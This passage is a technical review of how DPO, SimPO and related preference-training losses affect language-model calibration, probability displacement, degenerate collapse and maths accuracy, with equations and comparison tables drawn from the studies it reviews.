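The last column gives the share of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred the trained model's sample. Adapters are small sets of added weights that train while the original weights stay frozen.

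DPO stayed intact at three times the base budget, while SimPO collapsed on both base models when all parameters were trainable. These results aren't fully comparable, because the long DPO run used adapters. With adapters, SimPO didn't form a well at that budget either, though 28% of its samples were degenerate. Each SimPO result comes from a single seed.

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. This weakens the idea that SimPO is risky because it drops the reference model, an idea Huang and colleagues use to explain its higher ECE. Li and colleagues instead attribute DPO's lower risk to its low demand, but their other results complicate this explanation. At their lowest DPO beta, 0.0003, the formula gives a demand of about 92 nats, yet the dose exceeded 1 only with per-token averaging. SimPO also had a higher demand when training started from the SFT checkpoint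 than from the base models, but it collapsed only from the base models.

The SFT run is the most relevant to ordinary practice, because it used the SimPO developers' public checkpoint and settings. It formed no well even at three times the base budget, after nine passes over the data, but its text had clearly got worse. The reward model scored its samples higher than the SFT model's on 63% of prompts at the base budget, but on only 34% at three times the budget. Its samples also became much less likely under the SFT model, with the average negative log-probability rising from 1.35 to 3.86 nats per token.

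Li and colleagues use "diffuse degradation" to mean a loss of quality without a well. It was worse in SimPO runs from base models. Even at the base budget, these runs produced strings of unrelated words, as the lost probability spread thinly across the vocabulary. Adding the SimPO offset to a base model didn't reproduce this degradation, so the shared shift explains the wells but not the degradation.

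Preference metrics do not show either problem. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs on Llama-2, the better a model ranked held-out pairs, the less often the reward model scored its samples above the base model's (rank correlation −0.78).

### From displaced probability to calibration error

The effect on accuracy and confidence would depend on where the lost probability goes. The middle columns of this table are inferences from the mechanisms, because none of these studies reports ECE.

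| Destination | Likely effect on accuracy | Likely effect on confidence | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current favourite | Little change, as the top answer stays the same | Rises | Top-token probabilities along chosen responses |
| Another answer related to the pair | Can fall if the answer switches | Falls at first, then can rise | Probabilities of one-token answers |
| Many tokens at once | Falls | Probably falls | Spread of the lost probability, quality of samples |
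| One well token | Falls towards zero | Rises towards 1 | Share taken by the well, repetition in samples |

Squeezing most clearly leads to ordinary confident errors. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, squeezing raises that answer's probability, and all of the increase in ECE comes from the added confidence. A well would also produce near-certain errors, but any reader would notice them. Diffuse spreading should instead lower both accuracy and confidence, so ECE could rise or fall.

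Huang and colleagues' one-epoch results loosely fit this division. DPO's small increase in ECE came mostly from added confidence, as we would expect from squeezing, and SimPO's came mostly from lost accuracy, which looks more like diffuse spreading. However, Huang and colleagues didn't measure how much probability the chosen responses lost or where it went, so the match could be a coincidence.

DPO has been observed to raise top-token probability, which links it to confidence. Its effect on calibration is still only inferred, because a loss that doesn't constrain absolute probabilities allows underconfidence as well as overconfidence. For diffuse degradation, it is unclear even whether confidence rises or falls, because Li and colleagues scored the samples with the starting model, and text that is unlikely under that model may still have a high probability under the trained one.

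Testing the link would require a single run that tracks the chosen responses' probability, the top-token probability and the correctness of answers to questions outside the preference pairs. Separate questions are needed because displacement on a long training response is weak evidence of how confident the model will be about a short fact it was never trained on.

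## What preference labels teach about being right

Preference training can widen the margin between two responses and make both less likely, whatever the labels mean. The labels add another problem because they record which response an annotator thought better, not how likely either is to be true. For a question about when a bridge opened, an annotator may prefer a clear, friendly paragraph with the wrong year to a curt reply with the right one, or may choose between two wrong years because one has a better explanation. In every case, the training pair has the same form, with one response marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

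Xie and colleagues base their explanation of overconfidence on the difference between what SFT and DPO fit. SFT fits the probability of an output, while DPO fits the probability that one response is preferred to another. They conclude that the absolute probability of an output doesn't affect the DPO loss.

### How preference probabilities fix output probabilities

This argument is right about what DPO fits, but it makes output probabilities sound freer than they are. The same model supplies both. Let $q$ be the preference probability that DPO fits, which is $\sigma$ of the preference margin. Rearranging the definition of the margin gives

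$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Once $q$ is fixed, so is the ratio between the two output probabilities. If only two responses were possible, nothing would be left free.

When a prompt has more than two possible responses, comparing one pair doesn't determine that pair's total probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. Comparing more responses reduces it, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when the comparisons cover every possible response. Real preference data cover only a handful of the possible responses to each prompt, so much remains undetermined.

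DPO can also fail as a predictor of preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger model cannot always fix this, because DPO gives each response a single score. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, scores that fit both figures imply that 84% prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

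### Seventy per cent agreement and a 99% share

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute poor calibration to preference collapse. The term comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, who used it for models that virtually disregard minority preferences. In the 2025 account, training on a pair typically leaves the model with

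$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$$

The left side is the chosen response's share of the pair's probability, and the right side is the share of people who prefer it.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the chosen response, and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. The odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. With a beta of 0.18, the formula above raises 2.33 to the power 5.6, and the chosen response's share becomes 99%. At the usual beta of 0.1, the power is 10 and the share is 99.98%. The result also depends on where the reference model started:

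| Beta | Reference share 10% | Reference share 50% | Reference share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |

These shares are for the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. DPO fits a preference probability of exactly 70% in all nine cells, so a model can be perfectly calibrated about what people prefer and still produce the majority's choice almost every time. The share is below 70% in two cells, but at the low betas common in DPO, the exponent has a much larger effect than the starting point.

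A 99% share is not necessarily a mistake, because a model meant to give the better answer should usually give the one most people prefer. The 29-point gap also doesn't measure factual overconfidence. Confidence of 99% is far too high if the majority's choice is true in 70% of such cases, but slightly too low if it is always true. Preference collapse harms factual calibration only where agreement among annotators is a poor guide to truth.

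Collapse is also hard to detect by comparing whole responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B before its preference training, and one response often already had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect response length is the cause, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Even when both responses are the same length, an average difference of 0.025 nats per token over 200 tokens gives one of them a 99.3% share. A share above the level of human agreement therefore doesn't prove that preference training raised it.

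The share can also be too low. Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested three DPO models on UltraFeedback pairs, and the models gave the chosen response the higher total probability in only 71% to 75% of cases. In the rest, the chosen response's share was below one half, so the inequality fails there if the labels match what most people would choose.

### From responses to option letters

Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that the collapse carries over to unseen response pairs and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct. They tested four released models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), and on 2,000 harder school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of A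 to D.

| Model | ECE, mixed questions | Accuracy | Implied mean confidence | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.195 | 62.3% | 0.82 | 0.121 | 78.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 0.156 | 62.1% | 0.78 | 0.133 | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.201 | 63.3% | 0.83 | 0.132 | 75.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 43.4% | 0.58 | 0.085 | 52.3% |

The implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the models were overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, the three models trained with DPO were 16 to 20 points too confident on the mixed questions.

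These figures show that the models were miscalibrated, but not that preference collapse caused it. The table has no values from before preference training, and the paper compares training stages only for Tülu. The paper lists Vicuna as a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the appendix describes fine-tuning on user-shared conversations, which is SFT. The researchers also chose these models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and left out the original Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated. The results therefore can't show how common the problem is, although the researchers call it universal.

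The step from responses to letters is also untested. Supporting it would require showing that the models whose shares most exceed human agreement on preference pairs are also the most overconfident about option letters. Xiao, Hou and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they do propose a remedy, which is further fine-tuning on questions with known answers.

### One label, or many that disagree

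The 70% example assumes that DPO sees the 70%. Usually it sees one annotator's choice. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why this matters. If a share $p$ of the labels for a pair favours the first response, the average loss at margin $m$ is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The margin stops at 0.85 for a 70% split, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. For a unanimous pair it has no stopping point, and the ideal model gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the beta.

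A pair with one label is always unanimous. If 70% of the population preferred the same response in each pair, three annotators would still agree by chance on 37% of pairs, and five would agree on 17%. With a single annotator, 30% of labels would favour the minority's choice, and DPO would push the margins on those pairs just as far in the wrong direction. The margins in Huang and colleagues' UltraFeedback run peaked at 36.71, far larger than divided human opinion could justify.

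In a toy experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave DPO three possible responses and one label for each pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 steps, the model put practically all its probability on A at every beta they tried. They suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is less prone to this because developers regularise its separate reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

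*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to whole datasets in which every response appears once. Beta then affects only how fast the model approaches the extreme. Any model that gives the rejected responses zero probability is optimal, provided each chosen response keeps some probability, however little. The rest can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. One-sided labels can therefore explain extreme ratios within pairs, but not high confidence in the chosen response or in any fact.

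Their proof gives every response its own parameter, whereas a real model shares parameters across pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contrast a formal reply with a casual one, and annotators preferred the formal reply in 700 of them. If the model has learned only to recognise formality, it is fitting a 70/30 split, which has a finite optimum. If it later memorises the individual pairs, it is fitting a single label for each, and there is no longer a finite optimum. Single labels should therefore do more damage over repeated passes through a small dataset than in the first pass through a large one.

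### Noisy and soft labels

If disagreement between labels limits margins, some label noise should keep them down, but only when the model sees conflicting labels for the same or similar pairs. A random flip in a pair that appears only once doesn't limit the margin. *PLC-DPO* (2026) notes that such a flip turns the labeling error directly into a gradient.

Soft labels put the disagreement into every pair. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes conservative DPO (cDPO), which replaces each hard label with a soft one based on the noise rate. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the chosen response counts as 90% preferred and the margin stops growing at 2.2. With a beta of 0.1, that still lets the chosen response gain 22 nats in log-probability relative to the rejected one.

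Robust DPO, which also aims to handle noise, should have the opposite effect on margins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss. For an error rate of $\epsilon$ and a preference margin of $m$, it is

$$\frac{\epsilon\log\sigma(-m) - (1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the $\epsilon$ term that cDPO adds to its loss. This removes the average effect of flipped labels, including their restraint on the margin's growth. For a pair labeled once, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the push on the margin starts at 0.625 and never falls below 0.125, whereas in ordinary DPO it fades towards zero. Although both methods are meant to be robust to label noise, cDPO should therefore limit confidence, while rDPO should keep increasing it.

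Win rates can't show which prediction is correct. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared methods' win rates, but not their calibration, on a planning task with 10% to 30% label noise. As noise increased, ordinary DPO's win rate against the larger model PaLM 2-L fell from 83.0% to 79.6%, and cDPO's fell from 73.4% to 70.6%. cDPO lowered quality in that test, but the paper's own soft-label method did best at every noise level, so softening the labels need not lower quality.

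### When the label does mean "correct"

Some developers build each preference pair from a right answer and a wrong one. The label then indicates which answer is correct, but not how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. The right answer is labeled as preferred whether the model would get the question right 95% of the time or 30% of the time.

How DPO handles this depends on the rejected answer. Xie and colleagues drew it at random from the wrong options for tasks with fixed labels. Consider a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, with option $i$ correct in a share $p_i$ of them. When options $i$ and $j$ meet in a pair, $i$ wins with odds of $p_i$ to $p_j$, so the exact DPO optimum is

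$$\pi_\theta(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,p_i^{1/\beta}$$

With a beta of 1 and a reference model that rates the options equally, this optimum is perfectly calibrated. Xie and colleagues used a beta of 0.05, which raises each share to the power 20. If four options are correct in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of cases, the optimum puts 99.7% of the probability on the first, while SFT on the same correct answers would put 40% on it. This offers a more specific reason why SFT calibrated their model so much better than DPO. Both learn from correct answers, but DPO with a low beta exaggerates the differences in how often each answer is correct.

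The label tasks are a poor test of this because their starting model already gave nearly every label a confidence close to 1. The self-check on trivia is a better test. Its pairs set the right verdict, "Yes" or "No", against the wrong one, so confidence should jump from 0 to 1 where half the answers are correct. Before DPO, average confidence jumped from 0.23 to 0.98 between groups of answers that were 24% and 34% correct. After DPO, the jump came between groups that were 27% and 62% correct, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks moved the jump to about the same place, so this sharpening is not specific to DPO.

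For maths and trivia answers, the rejected response was an empty string. Because these pairs contain no wrong answers, they only teach the model to prefer a correct answer to an empty one, and the model can lower the loss just by making empty responses less likely. An empty response is also the closest thing in the data to declining to answer, and it is always rejected, however hard the question. The ECE results don't isolate the effect of the empty strings, because it was the self-check pairs that acted directly on the measured confidence.

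Pairs labelled for helpfulness or style can still affect a model's confidence in factual answers if annotators favour an assured tone. Developers can also build pairs that reward justified confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) trained a Mistral-7B DPO model further on a dataset built for calibration and more than halved ECE on three of six test sets. The method required a modified loss as well as new pairs, but the result shows that preference training need not worsen calibration.

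### Fewer errors flagged, with higher accuracy

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested whether a model recognises its own mistakes. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using data from 2,000 grade-school maths problems. One copy learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, with the incorrect ones sampled from the starting model where possible. The other learned from pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts on a proposed answer. At test time, each model solved a problem, then checked its own answer and marked it PASS or FAIL. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

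| | Before DPO | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% of 350 | 86.6% of 350 | 83.6% of 250 |
| Own errors flagged | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) |
| Right answers flagged | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |
| Errors among passed answers | 7.0% | 8.7% | 9.9% |

Both copies flagged a smaller share of their errors, although accuracy rose. The samples of errors are small, and the two drops are only 2.4 and 2.2 times their standard errors. Most of the drop can't have come from training on solutions removing the obvious mistakes and leaving the subtle ones. Even if the original model had flagged all 12 of the errors that disappeared, it would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%.

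Nikazad and Ramanujan infer that preference training makes a model more confident in its outputs. The figures also fit the simpler description that both copies answered FAIL less often, for right and wrong answers alike. For the copy trained on verdicts, 68% of the answers it flagged were wrong, up from 51% before training, so a FAIL became more reliable. This copy seems to have become less likely to answer FAIL without losing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If most of the proposed answers in its training data were correct, PASS would have been the preferred response in most pairs, and DPO would have amplified that imbalance. The paper doesn't give the proportion. For the copy trained on solutions, the share of flagged answers that were wrong fell to 40%, which suggests some real loss of discrimination.

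Both results are based on verdicts that the model wrote after some reasoning. They don't measure token-level ECE, because the researchers didn't record the probability of the model's answers, which could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. If the verdicts are scored as confidences, with PASS as 1 and FAIL as 0, ECE is 0.166 before DPO, 0.163 after training on solutions and 0.124 after training on verdicts. Calibration held steady or improved by this score because fewer false alarms made up for the missed errors, but a user relying on the model to catch its own mistakes would have been worse off.

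## When accuracy falls, and why SimPO can lose more

When an overconfident model loses accuracy, its ECE rises. In the one-epoch runs of Huang and colleagues, lost accuracy accounted for most of SimPO's increase in ECE but only about a third of DPO's. However, they tested only one SimPO setting on one model. In other experiments, SimPO has sometimes done much worse than DPO on maths problems and sometimes better. Both methods have also raised accuracy by a lot in some cases.

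### One codebase and four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026; not the Li who is first author of *ECHO*) reports the most controlled comparison of accuracy. Li's software, oxRL, uses the same model loading, data handling and optimiser for every method, so runs differ only in their loss. Li started from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the SFT runs used the dataset's solutions. The main test used GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it is in the expected format.

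Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 preference losses, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8% accuracy and SimPO 38.2%. Because 19 comparisons with DPO would produce some "significant" differences by chance, Li divided the usual 5% threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction). SimPO was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO after this correction. A fault in the data sampler affected many of the study's seeds, but the gap was still 10.4 points in three corrected runs of each method.

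Despite this gap, SimPO improved on the starting model, which scored 31.2%. SimPO added about 7 points, DPO 18 or 19, and SFT 23. The table uses the corrected runs where Li reports them.

| GSM8K accuracy, strict scoring | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
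| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO finished below its starting model only at 3B, and the scores in that column depend heavily on formatting. Li also reports flexible scoring, which accepts the right number without the expected format. By that measure, the 3B starting model scored 62.9%, and single runs of SFT, DPO and SimPO scored 44.3%, 42.9% and 40.6%. All three methods therefore lost 19 to 22 points, with SFT losing almost as much as SimPO, although strict scoring shows a gain for SFT and DPO. The gap between the two scores shrank after SFT mostly because the flexible score fell, though Li describes the smaller gap as a partial repair of the formatting.

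### How firm SimPO's first place at 7B is

At 7B parameters, the ranking reverses and SimPO moves from last place to first. Li attributes this to model size and advises developers not to rely on rankings from models of 3B or smaller. There are reasons to doubt that explanation.

The 7B runs trained only adapters, while the runs for the smaller models in the table trained all parameters. To rule out adapters as the cause, Li repeated the 3B runs with adapters and found almost no difference. But the adapter scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04% and 6.90%, match the original full-parameter scores to two decimal places, which would be a surprising coincidence for two such different ways of training. Li also had no full-parameter run at 7B, where the comparison matters most.

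SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points, about 1.4 times its standard error on a test of this size, and each score effectively comes from a single run. With flexible scoring, DPO leads with 85.0%, compared with 81.0% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of unusually good formatting. It could also mean that the model kept writing after giving its answer, because the flexible scorer usually takes the last number in the text. The 7B results show that SimPO doesn't always have a large deficit, but they're weak evidence that it becomes the best method in larger models.

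The differences almost disappear on tasks outside the training data. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, the 1.5B models scored 27.0% after SFT, 26.7% after SimPO and 26.5% after DPO, all within one standard error of each other. The average over three general benchmarks was 59.3% before training, 59.2% after DPO and 59.0% after SimPO. At 7B, the same average fell from 68.9% to 68.7% with DPO and to 68.4% with SimPO.

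Li concludes that the choice of loss matters mainly on the task the model trained for. The MATH result supports this better than the general benchmarks do. Those benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scorer compares the probabilities of the options, so a model can do well on them even if its written answers have deteriorated.

### The losses SimPO's developers reported

Meng and colleagues reported large drops in maths accuracy when they introduced SimPO in 2024. They trained on responses to UltraFeedback's general chat prompts, then tested the models on GSM8K.

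| Starting model | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with SFT | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-8B with SFT | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

Training lowered accuracy here, unlike in most of Li's strict scores. SimPO lost 5 and 7 points more than DPO with two of the starting models, and slightly less with the other two. The largest drops, of 18 and 19 points, came with the strongest starting model, where the two methods barely differed.

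The large drops were mostly in maths. On MMLU, neither method lowered any model's score by more than 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, SimPO raised all four models' scores, by up to 14 points. A drop on GSM8K is therefore no reason to expect a similar drop on factual questions like those Huang and colleagues used.

Meng and colleagues suggested that the accuracy loss could come from the training data, the training settings, and a mismatch between the chat format the models had learned and the test prompts. They also pointed to likelihood displacement. The right and wrong solutions in a maths pair can differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", so lowering the probability of the wrong solution can also lower that of the right one.

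Mismatched prompts can't fully explain the drop, because a later SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost accuracy in two evaluation set-ups. It fell from 68.7% to 55.7% in the original test and from 78.5% to 57.4% in the other. The learning rate also mattered, since the same training at half the rate left accuracy at 77.0% in the second set-up. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) independently found that a released SimPO model had the best chat scores in its comparison but did much worse on other benchmarks.

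### When DPO raises accuracy

Other models have become much more accurate after DPO. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested every training stage of two open models, Tülu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. These included MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model and benchmark | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
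|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1: GSM8K | 32.4% | 65.9% | 82.2% | 88.2% |
| Tülu 3.1: MATH500 | 15.7% | 30.6% | 45.1% | 48.8% |
| Tülu 3.1: MMLU | 41.5% | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.8% |
| Tülu 3.1: MMLU-Pro | 25.3% | 33.8% | 39.7% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2: GSM8K | 30.8% | 61.4% | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| OLMo 2: MATH500 | 14.3% | 22.2% | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| OLMo 2: MMLU | 35.8% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| OLMo 2: MMLU-Pro | 15.0% | 25.9% | 27.3% | 28.6% |

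Accuracy rose at the DPO stage in all eight rows. The GSM8K gains of 16.3 and 13.5 points are far too large to be explained by the choice of 200 questions, but some of the gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro could be due to chance. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) also report in *Insights into Alignment* that DPO and its variants improve mathematical problem-solving, though they help little with complex reasoning.

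Even where accuracy rose, the remaining mistakes could be harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues asked three language models to judge whether each answer was right, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning behind it. When a judge had at first accepted a wrong GSM8K answer from Tülu, seeing the reasoning led it to reject the answer 72% of the time after SFT but only 60% after DPO. Tülu showed no such drop on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent text makes errors more convincing. Another possible explanation is that DPO eliminated the obvious errors and left the subtle ones, which are harder to catch however the model writes.

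Starting accuracy doesn't explain why DPO helped Tülu and hurt the models of Meng and colleagues. The Tülu SFT model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had similar GSM8K scores, 65.9% and 68.7%, but DPO raised Tülu's score by 16 points and lowered Llama's by 19. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had extensive post-training, so it might have had more to lose. But the two models that Meng and colleagues prepared with SFT alone also lost 6 and 8 points under DPO, so earlier post-training can't fully explain the difference.

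The data look more important. Meng and colleagues used only general chat prompts, and *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that ordinary DPO didn't help either when an early SFT model was trained on UltraFeedback alone, as the average benchmark score fell from 55.7 to 55.2. Tülu's developers then built a broader mix of preference data. Li's runs also suggest that the data matter, since training on pairs from GSM8K raised the strict score at every model size with DPO and at three of the four sizes with SimPO. DPO also raised average accuracy in the runs by Xie and colleagues and by Parikh and colleagues, where the chosen answers were correct. However, none of these comparisons changes only the data, and Li's flexible scores at 3B show that training on maths data doesn't always improve maths performance.

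The starting model matters even when the data are similar. Meng and colleagues built the preference data for Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, in much the same way as for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But Gemma's GSM8K score rose from 87.4% before preference training to 88.5% after DPO and 88.0% after SimPO. They could not explain why the two models responded differently.

### What the reference model does in the loss

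Huang and colleagues blame SimPO's larger losses on its lack of a reference model. The usual argument is that a reference model keeps the trained model near its starting point. But as earlier sections showed, DPO's loss doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely. Its effect is easier to see in a version of DPO that divides by length, as SimPO does. Write $\ell(y)$ for a response's average log-probability per token. The expression inside $\sigma$ is

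$$\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)] - \beta\,[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$$

SimPO has the same first term but replaces the second with the constant $\gamma$. Meng and colleagues likewise note that the reference model in ordinary DPO sets a separate target margin for each pair, while SimPO uses one target for all pairs.

Suppose the starting model favours the rejected response by 0.5 nats per token. With a beta of 2, length-normalised DPO starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.12 after training shifts the gap by 1 nat towards the chosen response. SimPO with a gamma of 1 starts at 0.88 and is still at 0.5 after the same shift. If the starting model already favours the chosen response by 0.5 nats, both methods start at 0.5. SimPO therefore pushes harder than DPO on pairs where the starting model disagrees with the annotator. That could lower accuracy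 when the model was right and the annotator was wrong, though nobody in these studies tested this directly.

This view also explains why adding a target margin to DPO doesn't help. In *RainbowPO* (2024), DPO's performance fell steadily as the margin grew. *RainbowPO* interprets SimPO's margin as a substitute for the reference model. On that reading, the missing reference model and the target margin belong to the same explanation, because SimPO uses one constant margin where DPO has a different target for each pair.

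### Comparing SimPO with length-normalised DPO

SimPO is most usefully compared with length-normalised DPO, because both average log-probabilities over tokens but only DPO uses a reference model. Tülu's developers tried both methods on the same early SFT model, training on UltraFeedback with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| Method | Beta | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
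| SFT starting model | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |

The two runs with a beta of 10 are the best evidence that the reference model helps. SimPO lost 2.8 points and length-normalised DPO lost 0.5, even though the DPO run made about twelve times as many updates, with three times the epochs and a quarter of the batch size. With a beta of 2, however, length-normalised DPO did worse than either SimPO run despite its reference model, although its extra updates make the comparison unfair. The DPO scores span more than ten points, several times the gap at a beta of 10, and *Tulu 3* reports only one score for each setting.

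*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* provides a broader comparison with ordinary DPO. The table below shows the percentage-point change in the average over seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks after one epoch on UltraFeedback. The last column is for SimPO with a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses near its value under the reference model.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO with penalty |
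|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −2.8 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.3 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| OLMo-7B with SFT | −1.6 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

SimPO did better than DPO on two of the three models. Restoring the reference model through the penalty helped Llama, barely affected Mistral and hurt OLMo. The OLMo result is hard to interpret because SimPO worked best on that model with the smallest learning rate, margin and beta in the search, so the plain SimPO model may have changed less. If the missing reference model were the main cause of lost accuracy, the ranking of SimPO and DPO and the effect of the penalty should have been more consistent across models.

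*ECHO* has the most direct test of the reference model. Li and colleagues added a reference model to a per-token ranking loss, and text generation still collapsed. That loss had no target margin, so this kind of collapse doesn't require one. The result shows that a reference model isn't a reliable safeguard. But collapse is much more severe than losing a few points on GSM8K, so a reference model might still affect smaller drops in accuracy.

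### Length normalisation and unsuitable settings

Length normalisation alone is also unlikely to cause the drop in accuracy. The final Tülu 3 models used length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5, and Tülu 3.1 builds on the same DPO checkpoint, so the 16-point gain on GSM8K came from a training loss that averages over tokens. Normalisation does change the scale of beta, so a value that suits ordinary DPO can be far too low for SimPO.

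This matters for Li's result because Li ran SimPO with a beta of 0.1, the value used for DPO, and a gamma of 0.5, while SimPO's developers recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5. Li says that the 20 variants used their published default settings, which isn't true of SimPO. With Li's values, the chosen response must lead by $\gamma/\beta = 5$ nats per token before the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches zero. Its geometric-mean probability would have to be 148 times the rejected response's, compared with about 1.1 to 2.2 times under the settings Meng and colleagues used.

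The low beta also nearly removes the weighting that concentrates training on badly ranked pairs. The gradient weight is 0.62 when the two responses have equal average log-probabilities and falls only to 0.60 when the chosen one leads by one nat per token. Rafailov and colleagues had seen text break down when they removed the corresponding weight from DPO. At 0.5B, Li's training curves show a flat validation loss for SimPO, as one would expect if the model was still very far from the target.

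The 11.5-point deficit at 1.5B therefore applies to the settings Li used, but not to SimPO with the settings its developers recommend. Unsuitable settings don't fully explain SimPO's losses, though. SimPO did well at 7B with the same beta and gamma, and it lost 3 to 4 points in the Tülu experiments with a beta of 2 or 10.

Li's other losses are further evidence that the missing reference model alone is not to blame. Four of the 20 losses had no reference model, and they ranked first, sixth, nineteenth and last. ORPO ranked first with 53.9%, and it also averages log-probabilities over tokens. Both ORPO and CPO, which ranked sixth, add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. SFT by itself scored 54.4% on this data, so ORPO's good result may come mostly from that term. ORPO still shows that a loss can omit the reference model and average over tokens without scoring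 lower than DPO.

The missing reference model may account for a few points of SimPO's accuracy loss in some runs, but the choice of settings can matter more, and SimPO's disadvantage isn't consistent across starting models. Separating the causes would require length-normalised DPO and SimPO runs with the same beta, data and number of updates, plus a SimPO run with the margin, gamma, set to zero. Meng and colleagues did run SimPO without the margin, and its win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 21.5% to 16.8% with the Mistral SFT model, but they don't report that run's GSM8K or MMLU scores.

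## Learning rate, beta, epochs and the starting model

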